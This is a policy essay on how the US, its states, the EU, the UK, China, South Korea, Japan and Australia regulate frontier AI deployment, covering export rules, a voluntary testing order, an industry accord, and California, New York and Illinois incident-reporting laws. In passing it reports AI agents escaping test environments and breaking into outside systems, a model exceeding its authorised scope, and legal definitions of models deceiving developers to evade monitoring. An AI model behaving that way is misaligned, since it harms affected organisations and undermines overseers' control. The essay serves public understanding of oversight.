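# How governments should regulate the deployment of frontier AI by companies in competing national regimes

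## Companies, markets and the reach of national rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build such models and sell them worldwide. No international body licenses or inspects this trade. Each state writes its own rules, and several treat the technology as a matter of national security. A company's obligations therefore depend on where it has its headquarters, where its customers live and the form in which it provides the model.

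Because "very capable" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk". Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

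### Four forms of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use. Most people use frontier models as a hosted service, sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on computers the company controls. The company keeps the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the model. It can restrict or withdraw the service within hours, and a state with authority over the company can order it to do so. Withdrawing the service prevents users from causing further harm with it but does not undo the harm they have already caused.

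Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. A state can still tell websites to take the files down and forbid businesses to use them, which makes the model harder to get but does not remove copies already on private disks.

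A company may also give access only to selected partners, such as security firms that want to find and fix software flaws before attackers learn of them. If the partners use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can end their access at any time. If they receive the weights, control depends on how well they guard them, because a thief could copy the weights and publish them.

Developers also deploy unreleased models internally, for use by their own staff and software agents. The company can switch off such a model at once, but a government can order a shutdown only if it knows the model exists. The British MPs listed weak controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in their country's safeguards. They also cited recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. A model can evidently harm outsiders before its release,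 and rules that apply only from the point of sale do not cover that harm.

### Where a state can get a grip

A state can most easily enforce its rules on a company whose headquarters, staff and bank accounts are on its territory, because it can search the offices, demand documents and collect fines. Few states are home to frontier AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

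A state can regulate foreign companies that sell to its residents. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country who answers to the authorities. According to the US government's International Trade Administration, this duty can apply to a company with about $662 million in total yearly revenue, $6.6 million in yearly revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. This basis for regulation is weak because it lasts only as long as the company wants customers in the country.

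Computing hardware gives the United States a hold that no other country has to the same degree, since American companies design most of the advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office extended that hold to rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. (The odd wording has a simple origin. As the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records, President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and US documents now speak of "super intelligence".)

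According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a US licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Those companies are the ones with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This measure of performance multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training.

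The operator of a foreign data centre that already has the chips must also get permission from Washington if it starts renting them to such a customer. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but its legal basis looks uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and that it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its powers, apparently believing it needed one.

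This rule already depends partly on who the customer is. Export controls can also apply to the model itself, requiring a company to get a licence before people in a given country, or foreign nationals anywhere, may use it.

Governments can also influence AI companies as customers. They can refuse to buy a product without passing a new law, and this can affect sellers in any country, but only those that want public contracts. Australia used this power in February 2025, when it banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices. American legislators seem to want to preserve it. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would limit what states may demand of AI developers, would not restrict state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

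### Rules before and after the fact

Before-the-fact rules set conditions that a developer must meet before it releases a model. The developer may have to let an outside body test the model (a pre-release evaluation) or publish a safety framework, which is a written plan stating which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. After-the-fact rules apply once harm has occurred, through lawsuits, penalties and investigations. Incident reporting falls between the two, because it happens after something has gone wrong but may prevent a repeat.

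Many proposals would let regulators act both before and after deployment. British MPs on a select committee want a regulator that could delay or prohibit a deployment and suspend a running service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Whether a government regulates before or after release matters more for open weights than for hosted services. A government can have a hosted service withdrawn, which limits the harm from a mistake to what happens before then. Once a model's weights are public, a government can punish the developer but cannot retrieve the model, and a foreign developer with no local assets may ignore the judgment. But rules that apply before release require officials to predict from laboratory tests how a model will behave in use, and they delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

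### The regimes in December 2026

The United States has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, but none has passed. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* encourages developers to give the government early access to their models, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed, under the separate White House accord, to hire external auditors by the end of December. The government's testing centre at the Commerce Department, CAISSI, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its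 name twice. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what evaluations the centre now does.

Several states have gone further, and no federal statute overrides their laws.

| Regime | Binding or voluntary | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary for model safety; binding for chip exports | Before release, where the developer agrees: up to 30 days of government access before other trusted partners get the model. Chip rules apply at export and during later use | Nobody for the voluntary part; the Bureau of Industry and Security for chips |
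| US states | Binding on large developers: California since January 2026, New York from January 2027, Illinois with yearly audits from 2028. Connecticut has narrower duties on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers | Safety frameworks before release, incident reports afterwards | State authorities, chiefly attorneys general |
| European Union | Binding | From the moment a developer places a model on the EU market, and for as long as it stays there | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
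| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Before release, where the developer agrees | Nobody; UK AISI tests but does not regulate |
| China | Binding | Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, through a filing and a security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices |
| South Korea | Binding since January 2026, with most fines on hold for at least a year | Mainly while the service is in use | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
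| Japan | A statutory duty to cooperate, without penalties | No fixed moment | The national government, by guidance and public naming |

The figure of 30 days for the window in the federal row comes from the law firm A&O Shearman, which adds that earlier drafts of the order reportedly had 90 days.

Three of these countries host few frontier developers and have drawn different conclusions from that. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models only because developers let it. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* records that the King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned bills, did not mention further AI regulation. Ministers have since begun to consider reporting of serious AI incidents under a pending cyber-security bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But in 10 Downing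 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued at the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, and did not announce a law that would require them to.

South Korea has an AI law but limited means of enforcing it. The act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), and the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Yet the maximum fine for defying a corrective order is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), so the ministry's power seems to depend mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

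Japan chose not to include penalties in its AI Promotion Act of May 2025. The Act obliges businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the government can respond to a breach with guidance and, if necessary, by publishing the company's name. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the aim was to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country" after years of low investment and slow adoption.

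### One model in France and Australia

Suppose a company in San Francisco runs a new frontier model on servers in the United States and sells access to users in Lyon and Melbourne. The US federal government can ask to see the model before its release, but the company can decline. California can require the company to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents", serious events that each state law defines for itself. The framework covers the model wherever its users live, so people in Lyon and Melbourne get some protection from a law their own parliaments didn't help make. The US government could also require an export licence for the model and cut off users in both cities at once, even if the French and Australian governments objected.

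France has limited say over general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises them under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and, as a last resort, order the company to withdraw it from the whole EU market. France can still apply its ordinary law. Its courts can hear claims for damages, and its data-protection authority can act if the company mishandles personal data. Italy's data-protection authority did so in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month.

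Australia has no comparable AI statute. In December 2025 its government chose to rely on existing law, in this case mainly privacy, consumer and online-safety rules, most of which apply after something has gone wrong. It can ban the model from government computers. It could also pass an act like South Korea's, but it would have less leverage than the European Commission, because the company would weigh the cost of compliance against access to a market of some 28 million people rather than about 450 million. If the company rented servers in Sydney to be nearer its customers, Australia would gain jurisdiction over the data centre, and US export rules would still apply to the chips in it.

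If the company instead publishes the weights, firms in Lyon and Melbourne can download the model and run it themselves, and the company can no longer switch it off for anyone. The Commission can fine the developer and Australian regulators can pursue local firms that misuse the model, but neither can get the copies back. If the company keeps the model for internal use only, France and Australia have no sale to regulate. They would have to wait until one of the company's AI agents entered a French or Australian network, and then treat the intrusion as computer crime.

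People who agree on all of this still disagree about what governments should do. Some would rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Others would require published safety plans, incident reports and audits. A third group would attach binding conditions to market access, a fourth would have a government approve each model before release, and a fifth would have governments control, on national-security grounds, who may use a model. Any of these five approaches could be combined with an agreement between states. Their supporters disagree about whether strict rules drive companies or products away, whether one state's restraint gives its rivals the lead, and whether governments can wait for incidents before they act.

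## The case for voluntary agreements with developers

US federal policy is the lightest of these approaches. Officials ask developers to show them new models early and to promise certain internal controls, but companies that decline face no penalty.

Defenders of the policy credit the American lead in AI to the freedom that companies have had. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump attributes the lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach" with the Trump administration's "hand-in-hand" work with industry. The policy's defenders fear that binding rules would slow American companies and let foreign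 rivals catch up.

Supporters of voluntary agreements also doubt that legislators can keep pace with the technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Compute thresholds can also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Officials and companies can revise an agreement at a meeting, while amending a statute may take years.

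A model's developer has its weights, its training records and its own test results, while officials mostly know what the company tells them. A regulator with so little information might forbid harmless models and approve dangerous ones. Companies may also be more candid with officials who cannot punish them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's "AI czar", accused Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it and hurt start-ups. Large companies can afford compliance departments that small ones often can't, so strict rules could protect the firms they were supposed to restrain.

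The government should still pay attention to what new models can do. The administration has built a testing programme because of a single model.

### Mythos Preview and the turn to testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model can detect very complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. Anthropic claimed the model had already found thousands of vulnerabilities.

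A software flaw is most dangerous after an attacker learns of it and before the owner fixes it, so a model that finds flaws quickly favours whoever uses it first. A few weeks' head start lets defenders patch their systems before attackers, who need only one unpatched flaw, can use the model. Anthropic gave defenders that head start although no federal law required it to, and another company with an equally capable model might have put it on sale immediately.

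Trump began his term by revoking his predecessor's order on AI safety. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his White House was preparing to become "a gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models. Concern about hacking and national security prompted the change. That concern was much narrower than the usual list of AI risks, and the order that followed is similarly narrow.

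### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign a stronger draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed twelve days later gives the government up to 30 days with a model, while earlier drafts reportedly gave it 90. BGR's lobbyists thought some people might object to the 30 days but called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

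Most of what matters to developers is in section 3, where Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows.

Officials first build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

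The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects secret government systems, then decides whether a given model is covered. He must consult officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian testing centre, is only consulted on setting up the process, and the order does not name the centre. Developers can ask for a ruling while a model is still in development. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model was covered. It also could not sue under the order, which states that it creates no enforceable rights.

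If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Public release comes after that partner stage, which press accounts often omit when they describe the period as 30 days before release. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no date for the public launch, so the company decides both. Section 3 does not let officials delay a launch if they find something alarming, but they can warn the developer and use the time to repair their own systems.

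The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help, including access to covered models "where appropriate".

Section 3 ends with the clause that makes the whole scheme voluntary. Nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. It doesn't take away powers they hold under other laws, and it did not stop the government from issuing a directive on who could use Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released the same month.

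The binding parts of the order apply mainly to the government itself. Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding directives for defending civilian federal systems. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. He also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures fit the voluntary view well, because if officials can't predict which models will be misused, they may do better to protect the likely targets and punish the attackers than to regulate developers.

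### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

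On 4 August, officials presented the framework to the leading companies at the White House, and those present agreed to it. The administration did not then plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). It does not appear to have published it since.

Outsiders know about the briefing only from people who attended it or spoke to someone who did. The covered models are reportedly closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights, and have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies, rather than one lead agency, will review them. During the review, the model is kept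 in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have only limited use of it.

If that last detail is right, it goes further than the order, because a company that agreed to it would accept a temporary limit on internal deployment as well as on release.

The apparent exclusion of open weights is harder to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is most valuable for the models the framework seems to leave out. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese releases that worry American officials most. Supporters of the framework could answer that Alibaba or DeepSeek would never voluntarily hand a model to the NSA, so including open weights would burden only American developers. That is a fair reply, but it also shows a limit of the voluntary approach, which works only on companies with some reason to please the government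 in question.

### The White House Accord

Over the summer, AI agents belonging to several developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and some technology executives suggested slowing down. On 29 September Trump met a large group of executives and signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six of them: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

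In the one-page accord, the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each promises what the text calls four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. The accord covers more ground than the June order, since the controls must address biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They must also operate during training, before release.

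A White House task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA quotes the resulting White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had taken over.

| What each company promised in September | Date set in December | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
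| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and authority |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, and whether to publish the findings |
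| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | The company "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | How to respond to bad news |

Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without settled standards to apply. Even after the standards are set, the auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly and work out shared standards. If they do, the audits could become much more informative than they are likely to be in the first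 year.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", although nobody can enforce it. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

### Whether companies restrain themselves

The best evidence for voluntary agreements is that companies have sometimes held models back when no federal law required it. Mythos Preview is one case, and another is GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to OpenAI's flagship model, whose October release the company shelved at the end of September 2026. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

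Both decisions cost the companies sales and support the claim that developers know their systems best. Anthropic's staff learned what Mythos Preview could do before any government had a benchmark for it. The June order came about two months after the announcement and the framework about four months after, so an official approval process designed in response would have come far too late for the model that prompted it.

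But OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence than it may seem. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a bad product, and its customers would be among the first it harmed, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. It also had a reputation to repair after the summer's break-ins. A developer has less incentive to wait when a model works well for its customers and the danger is to strangers, as it would be if a few users misused the model to attack a hospital. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence because the danger in that case was mainly to strangers.

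Anthropic also provides the best evidence against voluntary agreements. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

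Anthropic's reversal gives critics of voluntary commitments a very clear example. The company, which had perhaps the strongest reputation for caution of any developer, made the promise and then rewrote it after coming under pressure from competitors. No outside body had to agree to the change.

The change has a serious defence. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, frontier AI still advances, and the careful company loses its influence over how that happens. Anthropic also built the new version around published safeguard roadmaps and risk reports, which may be more useful to outsiders than a pledge it might never have honoured. It also withheld Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping the pledge.

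Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is consistent with its revised policy. The company seems to have been ahead of its competitors in this kind of work, so it could hold back with little competitive risk. The revised policy leaves room for restraint in that situation but removes the commitment when rivals are close. If other companies reason similarly, voluntary restraint will be weakest in a tight race, which is when a mistake is probably most likely.

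A joint agreement could in principle make it easier for companies to wait, because each gives up less if its competitors wait too. But the accord's signatories promise to monitor their models and fix faults; they do not promise to delay anything. Several companies that build or deploy frontier models have not signed, and no Chinese developer has.

### Secrecy and favouritism

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy have criticized the unpublished framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration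 was concocting behind closed doors a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

Officials have good reason to classify the benchmark, because publishing its hacking tests would give attackers ideas and could let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Those concerns don't apply to the framework, which is not classified. Officials could publish who reviews a model, how they choose the trusted partners and what happens to a company that declines, without revealing any test questions.

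The habit of secrecy also makes official reassurance hard to assess. At the meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies discussed AI developers' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, but the statement gives the public no evidence for it.

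The other complaint is unequal treatment. Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, according to Nolan's source. Smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and some don't know whether they could submit a model. Trusted partners, such as banks or security firms, also gain a commercial advantage by using a powerful model weeks before their competitors.

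If defenders are to get a dangerous model before attackers do, someone has to choose which defenders get it. The White House denies that it is in the business of "picking winners and losers", but a better reply might be that the choice is unavoidable. Anthropic controlled the choice for Mythos Preview, and a company left to itself may well favour large customers over a rural hospital. Government involvement could make the selection fairer, though it would be easier to believe that it has if officials published the criteria.

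### What happens when a company breaks its word

A company that ignores the June framework or misses a deadline under the accord breaks no federal law. Supporters of voluntary agreements think this matters less than lawyers suppose, because companies have other reasons to comply. Companies want government contracts and good relations with an administration that controls export licences. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might also face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive customers.

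These pressures are real but uneven. An administration can use them against a company it dislikes and spare one it likes, and companies have little recourse because there is no published rule to appeal to. A deception claim also needs a definite promise, and "minimum internal standards" that each company writes for itself would be difficult to break.

The remaining pressure on companies is the prospect of legislation. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A credible threat of legislation could make companies keep their promises. But the same administration has tried to remove state AI laws, and each success weakens that threat, because companies have less to fear from breaking a voluntary promise if no legislature can make it a legal duty.

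The voluntary route has also been slower than its supporters hoped. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The six companies signed the accord exactly a year after Newsom signed the law, and their minimum standards are due four months after that. This comparison somewhat overstates California's speed, because its legislators spent most of 2025 on the bill and Newsom had vetoed a stricter one the year before. Still, a large developer that breaks its published safety framework can face a civil penalty in California, whereas the accord requires a developer that fails its audit to explain the failure to its own board.

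## The case for published safety plans, incident reports and audits

A government that does not yet know what to require of AI developers can start by making them disclose what they know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but people may suffer serious harm if they wait. The report supports the approach of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), under which developers design and publish their own safety practices and report serious incidents, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write stricter rules.

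Supporters of disclosure agree with supporters of voluntary agreements that officials know too little to regulate well, but they see this as a reason to require companies to provide information. They also doubt that companies will volunteer enough of it. California's legislators found that the main developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Companies that describe their models' dangers frankly give material to critics and competitors, and a legal duty to disclose stops others from gaining an advantage by publishing nothing.

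The duties are also fairly cheap to comply with, because the largest developers already write most of the documents and smaller ones are exempt from the heavier duties. David Sacks's worry that regulation will crush start-ups applies much less to these duties than to a licensing scheme.

### Three state laws

New York followed California with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The table below draws on the text of the three statutes: *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy from the AGORA database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its Illinois penalties and start date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate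 Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovering it | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened |
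| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
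| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company handles dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company still chooses its own danger thresholds and remedies.

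The company must also publish a transparency report when it launches a model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives officials some information about models used only inside the company. SB 53 lets the company propose a different reasonable reporting schedule, while New York allows one only with its office's agreement.

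The law requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable, at least until the company changes it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's consent. Under any of these laws, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause, provided it published its reasons. New York's law requires slightly more than California's, because developers must describe their safety practices "in detail".

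California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. In California, a large developer must give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

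### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same terms. It is any of these four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
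- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

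These are high bars for laws meant to gather early evidence. If a thief copied a model's weights and posted them online, the developer would not have to report the theft under the incident clause until someone was hurt, even though nobody could recall the model by then. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and copied patient records, the developer would probably not have to report that either, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth clause describes. Only that clause clearly covers warning signs before anyone is hurt. The other three mostly produce reports after serious harm, when officials would probably have heard of it anyway.

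One argument for a narrow definition is that if developers had to report every odd output, a small state office would be overwhelmed by trivial reports and might miss an important one. But legislators could have added a few specific near misses, such as any theft of weights, without creating that problem. California's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly broader definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage.

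The deadlines differ in length and may also start at different points. Suppose engineers notice gaps in a model's monitoring logs on 1 March. By 3 March they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the model deceived them in a way that meets the fourth definition, and on 17 March an investigation confirms it. New York and Illinois would require a report by 6 March. California's deadline is less clear because SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident. The report would be due by 18 March if the word means having good reason to believe the incident happened, or by 1 April if it means being sure.

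The 72-hour deadline is easy to meet because the report needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and the company can amend it later. Companies must also report once they reasonably believe an event qualifies, so their lawyers have less room to delay by prolonging an investigation.

In California and New York, any developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a frontier model must therefore report incidents but faces little penalty under these laws if it doesn't.

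### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders can still say little about what it has achieved. Incident reports and companies' assessments of internal use are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that officials can share the incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after redacting them. The Office of Emergency Services need not publish anything about incidents before its first annual summary, which is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalties under the law.

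The Carnegie report, published in November, is the best account of the year. It notes that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. That supports the case for collecting evidence but does not show that SB 53 made anyone safer. Ziosi and colleagues also treat some basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Those choices will largely determine whether the law produces useful evidence.

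They say California still has to build a stronger supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own progress. A published framework and a yearly update may be far too slow for that.

The report's contributors know the law well but are also close to it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Their account is best read as a defence of the law, though they admit it needs work.

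The clearest effect of SB 53 so far is that New York and Illinois copied its structure. They did so before seeing results, which conflicts somewhat with the idea of learning first and legislating afterwards. But the laws do include some provisions for learning from experience. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's office must propose amendments to its act from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029.

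### Checking what companies claim

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

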